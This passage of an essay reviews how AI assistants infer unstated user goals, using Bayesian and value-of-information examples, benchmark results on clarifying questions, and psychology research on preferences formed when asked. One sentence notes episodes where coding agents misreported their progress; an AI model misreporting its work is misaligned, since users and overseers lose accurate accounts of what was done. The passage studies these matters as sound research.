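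Cases become hard to classify when an undecided developer objects to a result, because the objection supplies something to compare the work with. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues record this as a misread intent caused by an underspecified instruction. That may be right if the developer had page buttons in mind from the start. But the transcript would look the same if the developer hadn't thought about buttons or scrolling until the scrolling page appeared.

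In the study, 26.95% of episodes count as misread intent, and 15.36% have an underspecified instruction as a cause. An instruction counts as underspecified if it left room for interpretation and the agent filled the gap incorrectly, which presupposes that there was a correct way to fill it. The study has no label for cases where the developer had not decided what they wanted.

Some such developers are probably in the data, since Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what an agent has produced. The study gives no way to count them. The "cannot determine" label, given to the cause of 26.85% of episodes, does not reliably identify them, because it is most common where an agent wrote faulty code or misreported its progress, and in those cases the missing evidence is usually about the software. Causes were also hard to judge in general, as two human experts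 gave the same cause labels in only 65% of a sample of episodes.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Tang and colleagues suggest running their analysis continuously on live sessions to supply test cases and ideas for improving agents. A wrong label would then lead to the wrong fix. Suppose Ben reads a draft about his father and replies, "No, this isn't it."

If the log lists Ben's prompt as the cause of the problem, he will be advised to say more. He may then make up an answer just to have something to type, such as "warm, about six minutes". The next draft can match that answer exactly and still leave him unhappy, and it will then look as if the model has failed twice.

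If the log lists the model's reading as the cause, the developers might use a more capable model or have it restate the task first. Ben would agree that the restatement matches what he asked for, but he would be no nearer to a decision. If they blame randomness and lower the temperature, he will get much the same draft every time and lose the variety that might have helped him choose.

Some systems build the wrong diagnosis into their design. Ram and colleagues describe a common pattern called "confirm or correct", in which the system proposes an interpretation and treats any correction as a sign that it guessed wrong, never as a new preference. If Ben says "take my father out" to see how the speech reads without him, such a system would conclude that Ben had never wanted his father in it. Almost none of the 198 systems in their review distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one, so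 they can give a passing experiment as much weight as a decision. Most also stick to one way of working with the user, even when the user's needs change.

Fourati and colleagues recommend finding out what the user is dissatisfied with. They imagine someone who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, gets several good ones, and realises that they would prefer a cosy neighbourhood café. Brightening the pictures would not help. Ben's "no" could likewise mean that the stories about his father are badly told, or that, after reading them, he doubts he wants to tell them at a wedding. A better draft of the same speech would help only in the first case.

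## How an assistant infers a target the user has not stated

Ana is easier to help than Ben because she already wants something specific. She has not mentioned dry humour or the boat, but her answers to questions are evidence about both. To use that evidence, an assistant needs a list of possible targets, a probability for each one, and an estimate of how someone with each target would answer.

### Updating on an answer

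Suppose the assistant has narrowed Ana's speech down to four possibilities: funny with the boat story, funny without it, serious with it, and serious without it. It has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 0.25. These starting probabilities are the *prior*.

The assistant asks whether she wants a funny speech. People sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly, so the assistant assumes she will answer correctly 90% of the time. The *likelihood*, which is the chance of a "yes" given the speech she wants, is then 0.9 for each funny speech and 0.1 for each serious one.

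Ana says yes. Following Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each prior by the likelihood of a "yes", then divides by the total, 0.5, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

- each funny speech: 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.45
- each serious speech: 0.25 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.05

Statisticians measure the remaining uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. This uncertainty, called entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. Four equally likely speeches give 2 bits, and the new probabilities give about 1.47, so Ana's answer removed about 0.53 bits. A "no" would have removed the same amount, so the question's *expected information gain* is also 0.53 bits. Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes.

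The same number comes from looking at the answer instead of the speech:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the target is known = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53

Before Ana replies, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer. Even if it knew which speech she wanted, 0.47 bits would remain because she might answer wrongly. Her reply therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about her target. If the assistant next asks about the boat and she says yes, with the same reliability, the probability that she wants a funny speech with the boat rises from 0.45 to 0.81.

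Some targets, such as wedding speeches, have too many possibilities to list. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose candidates. In the paper's main test, the game of 20 Questions, the model suggests people or things that might be the answer, discards any that contradict the replies so far, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then drafts several questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. In an example with famous people, asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits because the question splits the candidates almost evenly and has a clear answer, while asking whether the person was born in Antarctica gains nothing.

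This method raised the win rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the same models to ask questions. Discarding candidates was important because even strong models often proposed ones that earlier answers had ruled out.

### When a question is worth asking

A question can be informative without being useful. Suppose the right tone is worth 6 points to Ana and the right choice about the boat is worth 4. If the assistant writes a draft without asking anything, it has an even chance of getting each one right, so the draft is worth 3 + 2 = 5 points on average. Asking first about one of them changes this:

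- after asking about tone: 0.9 × 6 + 2 = 7.4
- after asking about the boat: 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6

The value of a question is the expected worth of the best draft after the answer, minus the expected worth of the best draft now. By this measure, the question about tone is worth 2.4 points and the question about the boat 1.6, although each yields 0.53 bits of information. If the time and patience Ana spends on each question are worth 2 points, the assistant should ask about tone and guess about the boat.

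*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and gives the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

The calculation also changes if Ana can correct a draft. Suppose correcting the tone subtracts 2 points, the same as answering a question, and is equally reliable. If the assistant drafts first, she will need to correct only half of the drafts, so the expected loss is 1 point. Drafting first is then worth 7.4 − 1 = 6.4 points, and asking first is worth 7.4 − 2 = 5.4. Asking makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo, such as deleting a file or buying a non-refundable ticket.

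In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that decides before each step whether to ask a question or act. It keeps a short list of possible intents, predicts how a user with each intent would reply, and asks only if the expected benefit, minus a penalty for asking, is greater than that of acting immediately. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they generally asked fewer questions when they used more reasoning effort.

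### The same calculation for Ben

Now suppose the assistant treats Ben like Ana. It lists four equally likely speeches, two that mention his father and two that don't, and asks whether he wants his father mentioned. Ben hasn't decided, but he feels he ought to answer. He is as likely to say yes as no, and he says yes.

The assistant repeats the earlier calculation. The probability of each speech that mentions Ben's father rises to 0.45, that of each of the others falls to 0.05, and uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1.47. But Ben had made no decision, so no answer was correct. The 0.53-bit gain comes entirely from the assumption that he would answer correctly 90% of the time.

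With the right likelihood, the gain is zero. Ben has a 50% chance of saying yes whichever speech is under consideration, so knowing the "target" would leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about his answer, and 1 − 1 = 0. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether a mystery person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict (0.89 bits), but it is almost as hard to predict when you know who the person is (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits. An assistant can therefore use the theory to identify a useless question, but to set the likelihood correctly for Ben, it would already have to know that he was undecided.

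An obvious repair is to add "not decided" to the list. Suppose the assistant gives it a probability of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 equally among the four speeches. Ben is asked the same question and again says yes:

| Possibility | Before | Chance of "yes" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two speeches with his father | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Each of the two speeches without him | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
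| Not decided | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Ben's "yes" makes the assistant more confident about what he wants if he has decided, but it doesn't help the assistant tell whether he has. Under these assumptions, half of decided people and half of undecided people would say yes, so the chance that Ben is undecided is still 0.2, as it would have been after a "no".

The prior need not be so even. The assistant might think that most people who have decided would mention a late father, and put 0.6 on speeches with him, 0.2 on speeches without him and 0.2 on "not decided". A "yes" then lowers the chance that Ben is undecided to 0.15, and a "no" raises it to 0.29. Either answer is weak evidence of whether he has decided, and someone who has firmly decided to leave his father out would look more undecided after answering "no". The assistant would learn more by offering "I haven't decided" as an answer, or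 by asking again later to see whether Ben answers the same way.

Even if the assistant knew that Ben was undecided, it would still not know what to write. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework, the user's intent determines how much each result is worth. The assistant can score a draft for Ana against "funny, with the boat," but it cannot score a draft that mentions Ben's father against "not decided." Someone would have to supply that score, which is the same number that was missing from Ben's mean squared error.

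### How well current systems recover a hidden target

When a target exists, researchers can hide it from an assistant and measure how much the assistant recovers. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early baseline, tested 11 models as travel agents. The simulated travellers only hinted at what they wanted. For example, a traveller who preferred direct flights might mention a packed schedule. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a traveller's preferences only 20% of the time. In the main test, the best model's questions drew out about 26% of the preferences.

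*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separates finding out what the task is from carrying it out. (A POMDP is a model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden.) A simulated user begins with a vague request. For example, a user who wants a particular toy excavator says, "I need something to keep him busy." The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct, in a separate conversation that the user does not see.

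When they stopped asking questions and committed to a task, the 14 models ranked the right one first in an average of 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Results varied widely between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 61% on the coding tasks. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may understate what the models could do. Some models hardly used the conversation. GPT-5.4, for example, typically committed within about two turns, regardless of the kind of task.

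Dai and colleagues then had 50 people play the assistant in an easier version of the shopping test, where users started with fairly concrete requests. The people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. This comparison covers only five products, and results varied widely between them. Twelve of the 14 models found the right dog treats more than 80% of the time, but 13 of the 14 never found the right travel mug.

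In a follow-up, the models' median score rose to 49.5% when they read the human assistants' conversations, about the same as the human assistants' own score. This helps to explain the gap, since the models could work out the target from good answers but had not asked the questions that would produce them.

Models seldom ask questions without being told to, either. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, wrote 500 planning problems in which a person tells a robot only some of their goals. Each model received the person's plan, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the robot's situation, and had to list all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question until they were instructed to.

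Asking questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. On problems about stacking blocks, Gemma 4 26B listed exactly the right goals 13% of the time before asking questions and 42% after. On problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5 27B fell from 52% to 37%. Both models also added goals the person did not have more often after asking, and the share of Qwen's answers with such goals rose from 11% to 36%. The replies to their questions may partly explain these results, because they came from another language model that sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes made false statements about them.

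Training can improve an assistant's questions considerably. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of hidden details it recovered from a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, its recovery rate rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask no questions, the trained model recovered only 13.6%, slightly less than the untrained one, so the improvement came from asking and not from better guesses.

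The trained model also worked with real people. Over 456 rounds in total, 76 participants tried to get an assistant to recreate a photograph, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, spent 440 seconds instead of 534, and got pictures closer to the original. But the questions and answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more words overall.

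The participants could look at the photograph throughout and wrote requests with a median length of 74 words, but they still left out details that a good question could recover. Ana might also forget to mention that her sister hates long toasts. An assistant that asks about length avoids a wasted draft, and Ana can check the result against what she already wanted.

### Every simulated user has an answer

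All of these tests fix the right answer before the conversation starts. Dai and colleagues describe the correct task as "fixed throughout the episode", and only how much of it the user has revealed can change. The simulated user in Pranav M R and colleagues' training has the full description of the photograph, and the model that answers questions in Sikes and Sreedharan's test has the full list of goals. Qian and colleagues built their test partly because people often make requests before they have fully formed their goals, but they simulate an "oracle user" whose preferences are set in advance.

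Without a fixed answer, researchers couldn't say that a model had recovered 78% of the hidden details, or tell good questions from lucky guesses. But because the answer is fixed, a high score is evidence that a model can help Ana, not that it can help Ben.

A language model playing a user sometimes responds to an assistant's questions by making up preferences that were not in its instructions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could discover "fixed latent preferences", with success rates from 32% to 98% depending on the task. In one example, the simulated user wants restaurants in Mumbai, and its instructions gave it only one preference, to avoid spicy food. When one assistant asks about cuisine, the user claims to like Indian, Italian and Chinese food especially. When another assistant asks, the user claims to be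 particularly interested in authentic Indian dishes, and a turn later in the cooking of Maharashtra.

A real person with no view on cuisine might say "I don't mind" or "I'm not sure", and the assistant would then know whether to choose for them or help them decide. An assistant can't learn the difference from a simulated user who always has a ready answer. Training with such users could make the problem worse, because it rewards the assistant for asking until it gets an answer, and Ben would probably give one eventually.

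Studies with real participants can also miss users' uncertainty about what they want if the experiment supplies the target. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the photograph in their study gave people "a stable target", whereas people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated users with real ones, but the real users described tasks they had already completed. They list "genuine task uncertainty" among the things their simulator cannot capture.

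### When the target changes during the conversation

A target that changes is harder to infer than a fixed one, because old answers become misleading. Suppose Ana has twice told the assistant that she wants a funny speech. If each answer is 90% reliable, it multiplies the odds by 9, so two answers move them from even to 81 to 1 in favour of funny. Then her sister has a difficult week, and Ana decides on a serious speech instead. If the assistant assumes that targets never change, her next two "serious" answers only bring the odds back to even, and it needs a third to conclude that she more likely wants a serious speech.

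To fix this, the assistant can allow for a change of mind. If it assigns a 10% chance to Ana having switched since her last answer, a single "serious" cuts the probability that she wants something funny from 99% to 47%. However, a careless answer then misleads the assistant more.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test of this problem adapted from existing tests of AI agents in online shopping, retail customer service and airline bookings. Users start with a flawed request that may omit a requirement, get a fact wrong or use an ambiguous word. They also have limited patience. In the standard set-up, each user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected proposal. Users may also change what they want without saying so, sometimes because a question has made them reconsider.

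Asking clarifying questions helped most where mistakes had larger consequences. An agent that never asked scored 52.5% on shopping, 49.9% on retail service and 46.6% on airline bookings. The best agents, all built by Zhang and colleagues for comparison, scored 58.0%, 71.6% and 59.5%. One published method that did ask scored 45.6% on shopping, below the agent that never asked. Scores fell when users changed their minds, but they fell less for agents that were better at clarifying.

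An agent could also score well without finding out what the user wanted. On shopping tasks, the method from *BED-LLM* earned about half its points in conversations where it had not recovered every hidden requirement but had guessed the rest well enough. If an assistant arrives at the right speech for Ana by luck, she might not mind, but it may be wrong the next time.

The problem is also common outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations with a commercial AI agent and found a mismatch between request and intent in 23.7% of them, counting only cases on which two automated judges agreed. The mismatched conversations took more tool calls and got lower ratings. The judges compared each request with an intent that the platform had extracted from the conversation, so the figure does not measure how many users had not yet formed an intent.

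In Drift-Bench++, users change from one definite intent to another. Zhang and colleagues prepare the alternatives in advance and check that the agent can complete each one. For example, one shopper begins by wanting black, wide-leg jeans in a particular size for under $20. The shopper might then add a requirement for faux fur, drop the size, switch from black to grey, or move on to different jeans altogether. When a change happens, the software picks one of these alternatives at random and judges the agent by the new intent from then on. Whenever the shopper cares about the colour, they have already chosen one.

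Dropping the size makes the shopper indifferent to it, like Cal, because the test then accepts jeans in any size that meet the remaining conditions. The changes set off by a question come closest to Ben's case, since a question may make a person think about something for the first time. Here, though, the shopper answers from the old intent, and the software may then switch to a new one drawn at random. Ben would have no old intent to answer from, and he was hoping to avoid a random draw.

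## How to tell whether someone has a preference or forms one when asked

Researchers write down a simulated shopper's preferences before a test begins, so they can check any answer against that list, but no such list exists for Ben. If an assistant asks whether he wants his father in the speech and he says yes, he may be reporting a preference he already had or forming one as he answers. Psychologists call the second possibility *preference construction* and have argued with economists about it for some fifty years.

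In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Ana is reporting a preference she already has, accurately or not. Ben may be more like the third umpire, forming a preference as he answers the question about his father.

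*Knowing What You Want* (1980, reprinted 1988), by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, examines "labile" values, meaning ones that shift easily. Careful questioning is a neutral way to measure what people want if they already know. If they don't, the questions can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or make a vague opinion look clear and strong. If an assistant asks Ben whether he wants a warm or a formal tribute to his father, for example, it hints that a tribute is the normal thing to do.

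In 1991 Fischhoff described two extreme views of how people answer questions about their values. In the first, they have an answer ready for any question. In the second, they have a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, lean toward the second view and add that people look for cues as they work out an answer, including from advertisers and politicians. Ben loved his father and does not want to upset his sister. He held both values long before anyone asked him for a speech, but he has not yet worked out from them what to say.

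### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The longest-running evidence for construction comes from gambling. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic took an experiment to the floor of a Las Vegas casino and offered players pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 in 12 to lose 24
- a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 in 12 to lose 5

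Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, since (11 × 12 − 24) / 12 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 both equal 9. Players first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. Of the players who chose the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Preferring one bet when choosing and the other when pricing is called a *preference reversal*.

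Slovic thinks this happens because a question about money draws attention to the money. Players who have to name a price start from the 79 chips and don't adjust downward far enough, while those who have to choose focus more on the chance of winning. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these results. They listed thirteen reasons why the results might not matter to economics, including that psychologists had run the experiments. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Letting people say they were indifferent was important because someone who values two bets equally might choose one and price the other slightly higher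 without preferring either.

A reversal could still come from a stable preference and a bad measuring method. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by asking people to compare each bet with a sum of cash that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. Someone who prefers the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot has circular preferences. Only 10% of the reversals fit this pattern. Most often, people had overpriced the long shot. They had priced it above the cash on offer but chose the cash over the bet.

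Slovic warns against concluding that choices reveal the true preference, even though people's choices mostly agreed with each other and the prices did not fit them. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved lives more cheaply. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which method was faulty. Slovic and two colleagues concluded that people who survey the public about such questions should help respondents build their preferences instead of trying to uncover existing ones.

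### Prices that follow a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then wrote down the most they would pay. They knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which of the two they preferred even though they had little idea what either was worth to them.

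Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper starts with a range of acceptable prices. Someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine will refuse it at $40, but has no settled answer at $25. They answer anyway, and then keep later answers consistent with the first. Ben is similarly unsure how long his speech should be. His slot rules out twenty minutes, but if someone asks whether six minutes sounds right, he may say yes and build the rest of the speech around that length.

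The students might have taken the number as a hint about what the product was worth. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used unpleasant noises, which have no market price and which people can hear before naming a price. They divided 132 people into three groups. They asked one group whether they would listen to a noise again for 10 cents, asked another the same about 50 cents, and gave the third no starting price. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for each of nine more noises. People who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and people who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. The gap between them did not close over the nine rounds, even as they gained experience of the noise.

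A further experiment gave 44 students three different noises and three starting prices, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or the reverse. The first price had the most lasting effect. For the third noise, the group that had begun with 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45 cents, while the group that had begun with 90 and just seen 10 asked for 63. If people simply followed the latest price, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more. If the prices were useful information, both groups should have asked for the same amount, because by then everyone had seen the same three prices.

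Competition did not remove the effect either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups, bids within each group converged, but groups with different starting prices still settled on different values. Agreement among bidders can therefore make an arbitrary value look well-founded.

These results are less secure than the casino ones. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found a very weak effect for common goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that that team's results were entirely consistent with the original. Starting numbers reliably influence people's estimates of facts, but the evidence that they influence product prices is mixed. Preference reversals,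 by contrast, kept appearing even after economists had spent years trying to get rid of them.

### The case that the preference was there all along

Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and their answers become more consistent as they gain experience and see what their choices lead to. Itamar Simonson made the related argument in 2008 that shoppers can be disposed to like a product they have never come across, and that this disposition becomes apparent once they try it.

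Practice makes people more consistent in some settings. According to Slovic, two teams finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, found an improvement without feedback or new information. They had 308 people choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. By the end, 57.5% were choosing as if they had a single consistent ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as at the beginning, and they were also choosing faster.

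Plott would predict this consistency, but someone who makes up an answer and remembers it will also become consistent. Ariely and colleagues point out that orderly choices may show only that people remember their earlier ones. Penalties don't help separate the two explanations, because a player who loses money whenever a price and a choice disagree will learn to make them agree, and can do so by changing either one.

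A better test is whether people given different starting points end up with the same preferences. If they are discovering a preference, the effect of a misleading first number should fade. It did not fade in the noise experiments, which favours the view that people form preferences when asked. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects all completed the first round under the same conditions, so their results do not show whether a different start would have produced a different ranking.

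Discovery explains the comparisons better. Nearly everyone ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number. In another noise experiment, the number changed how much payment people asked for, but not where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus and dropping an ice cream. An assistant should probably trust Ben more when he compares two drafts than when he rates, from one to ten, how much he wants his father in the speech.

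Both accounts can be right about the same person. Ana has a preference about the boat that a starting number is unlikely to change. But she may have no idea what she would pay a professional to write the speech, and if so, a starting number would influence her as easily as it did the business students.

### Recognising an objective on a list

Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney reported in 2008 that people who listed their objectives for a decision left out nearly half of the ones they later identified as relevant. The participants rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed.

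People may have had these objectives already and failed to call them to mind, which is the natural reading, or they may have formed some of them while reading the list. A ticked box doesn't show which happened. Ben would probably forget to list "no swearing in front of my grandmother", though he would tick it at once if he saw it. He would also tick "guests who never met my father should not feel left out" if he had never thought about it before, found it reasonable and cared about it from then on.

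Asking what he would have done before he saw the list helps tell them apart. He would have rejected a draft full of swearing without any prompting, so that requirement was already affecting his choices. Researchers could show an option that violates an objective to some people before they see the list and to others afterwards. If both groups reject it equally often, people probably already had the objective. If only those who have seen the list reject it, the list may have created the objective or reminded them of it. Adding a few objectives that hardly anyone should care about would show how readily people agree with whatever is on a list.

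The same doubt applies to the 25 sweater shoppers, most of whom could state a preference once they had seen examples. No experiment of this kind can answer the philosophical question of whether Ben's strong but unnoticed leaning would already count as a preference.

### Asking the same thing twice

The assistant learned nothing from Ben's single "yes" about whether he had decided, but it can learn something from two answers. Suppose again that there is a 0.2 chance that Ben has not decided, and that his answers are 90% reliable if he has and random if he has not. The assistant asks whether he wants his father mentioned. Later it rewords the question and asks whether the speech should stick to the couple and leave his father out.

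If Ben has decided, his answers conflict only when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a chance of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If he has not decided, they conflict half the time. After a conflict, Bayes' rule gives

chance that he is undecided = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.18) = 0.10 / 0.244 = 0.41

If Ben's two answers conflict, the probability that he is undecided doubles to 0.41, but it is still more likely that he has decided and answered carelessly once. If they match, the probability falls to 0.13. After a conflict, a third answer does not change the probability, because it always makes the split two to one. A fourth would raise it to 0.66 if the answers split evenly, or lower it to 0.30 if they split three to one, but Ben might reasonably have stopped answering by then.

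All of this assumes that the answers are independent. Ben will probably remember what he said the first time and may feel that he should stick to it. Suppose that an undecided person repeats their first answer 80% of the time:

| How an undecided person gives the second answer | Chance Ben is undecided after matching answers | After conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 0.13 | 0.41 |
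| Repeats the first 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The test is now almost worthless. The noise experiments suggest this is a real danger, since people's first answers shaped their later ones even when the noise had changed. Waiting longer and changing the wording should make the answers more independent. But Ben may make up his mind during a long wait, and then give two conflicting answers that were both true at the time. A large change to the wording of a question may turn it into a different question. Someone who chooses a bet and then prices it gives answers that conflict in a predictable direction, which the 90% figure does not account for.

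Changing the order of the options is another version of the same test. In one of the noise experiments, 90 students named prices for noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. Both groups priced the 300-second noise second, but students who started with the shortest noise asked for $5.56 on average, while those who started with the longest asked for $3.65. A company with many users could likewise show some of them the speech with the father first and others the speech without him first. If the order changed a lot of choices, many of those users had no firm preference. The result would not show which users, because each one reads a first draft only once.

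### Letting people say that they have not decided

It seems easier to offer "I haven't decided" as an answer. The difficulty is that people choose such an answer for several reasons.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to pick a patient every time, while another 62 could leave the choice to a coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%.

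If the people who chose a coin flip were indifferent, forcing them to choose should have split them about evenly between the patients. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote, but they got 83% when people had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. Leaving out the coin flips doesn't predict the 83% either, because it gives the more popular patients 89%.

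Many of the people who asked for a coin flip therefore seem to have leaned towards one option. McElfresh and colleagues discuss several reasons why someone with a leaning might still not choose. Both options may be bad, or each may be better in some respects. People also dislike "playing god" and prefer to leave a moral decision to someone or something else. Ben would not want a coin flip at all. An assistant should let people say "I don't mind", "I haven't decided" and "I'd rather you chose" separately, since it should respond differently to each.

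How much "I haven't decided" tells us depends on how many decided people would also say it. Suppose that 60% of undecided people would give this answer if they could. If only 5% of decided people would give it too, hearing it from Ben raises the probability that he is undecided from 0.2 to 0.75. If 30% of decided people would give it, perhaps to avoid responsibility, the probability rises only to 0.33, which is lower than it would be after two conflicting answers.

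In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti gave people a financial reason to be honest about whether they had a preference. Subjects ranked gambles and could say if they were unable to rank some of them. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from these rankings and used the estimates to decide what to pay them, so anyone who invented a ranking risked getting a gamble they did not want. About 40% of subjects said they could not rank some gambles, though they did not say so often. When subjects had to choose, their choices became less consistent.

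Dohmen and Gerasimou note that two other experiments also found unforced choices to be significantly more consistent than forced ones. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suspected this in 1957, when they wrote that inconsistency often appears when someone "forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives".

This is some of the best evidence that people have preferences on some points and lack them on others. If they made up every answer on the spot, letting them skip a few should not make their other answers much more orderly. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may also skip the pairs on which they have a faint preference, where they would make the most mistakes.

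### Making people pay to wait or to change their minds

Anyone can say they are undecided, so some experimenters attach a small cost to not choosing. Dohmen and Gerasimou let their subjects avoid or put off choosing at a small expected loss. Every lottery on offer paid money, so a person who put off choosing probably found the choice difficult rather than rejecting the options as worthless. Subjects did this rarely, and mainly when no lottery was clearly better or the lotteries were complicated.

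Cal would not pay to wait because any option suits him now, and Ana would not because she already knows which speech she wants. Ben might, but the cost has to be small, or he will name an answer just to avoid it. There should still be some cost, because people who were merely tired would also put off the choice if waiting were free.

Gerasimou, whose gift-card experiment found so many ties, instead charged subjects for changing their minds. At the end, subjects saw the randomly drawn menu again, and those who had marked only some of its items made a final choice from it. They kept all their starting money if they picked an item they had marked and lost part of it if they picked another.

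Someone who marks two gift cards gets one of them at random. Cal likes both equally, so he can safely mark both. If Ben cannot decide between them but minds which he gets, he does better to mark one and accept that he may have to pay if he changes his mind. Gerasimou's subjects marked both items on 16% of two-item menus, and these answers are fairly good evidence of indifference.

Choices from a three-item menu are harder to interpret. Ben can rule out one card and mark the other two, which lets him put off the decision until the end at no cost. Someone who likes those two cards equally would mark the same two. Subjects marked two of three items 47% of the time, so some of the ties that Gerasimou found may come from people who had not made up their minds. Subjects also had to mark at least one item on every menu, so an undecided person had no way to say so. Letting them leave a menu blank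 for a small fee, as Dohmen and Gerasimou later did with lotteries, would help to distinguish indecision from indifference.

An assistant cannot fine Ben for changing his mind, but it can use deadlines that already exist. Before it sends the speech to be printed, it can tell him that changes after tonight will be difficult. If he approves a draft straight away, he has probably decided. If he asks for another day, he may still be undecided, although Ana might also ask for a day to check the spelling of the groom's surname.

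### Developers who stray from their stated intention

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, studied tasks closer to what people ask of AI systems than bets and gift cards are. They followed computer science students who spent four months building a web application with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Before each conversation, students had to state an intention, such as generating code, fixing a bug or asking about a programming language. They could pick from a list of seven or write their own, and could not change it until they started a new conversation.

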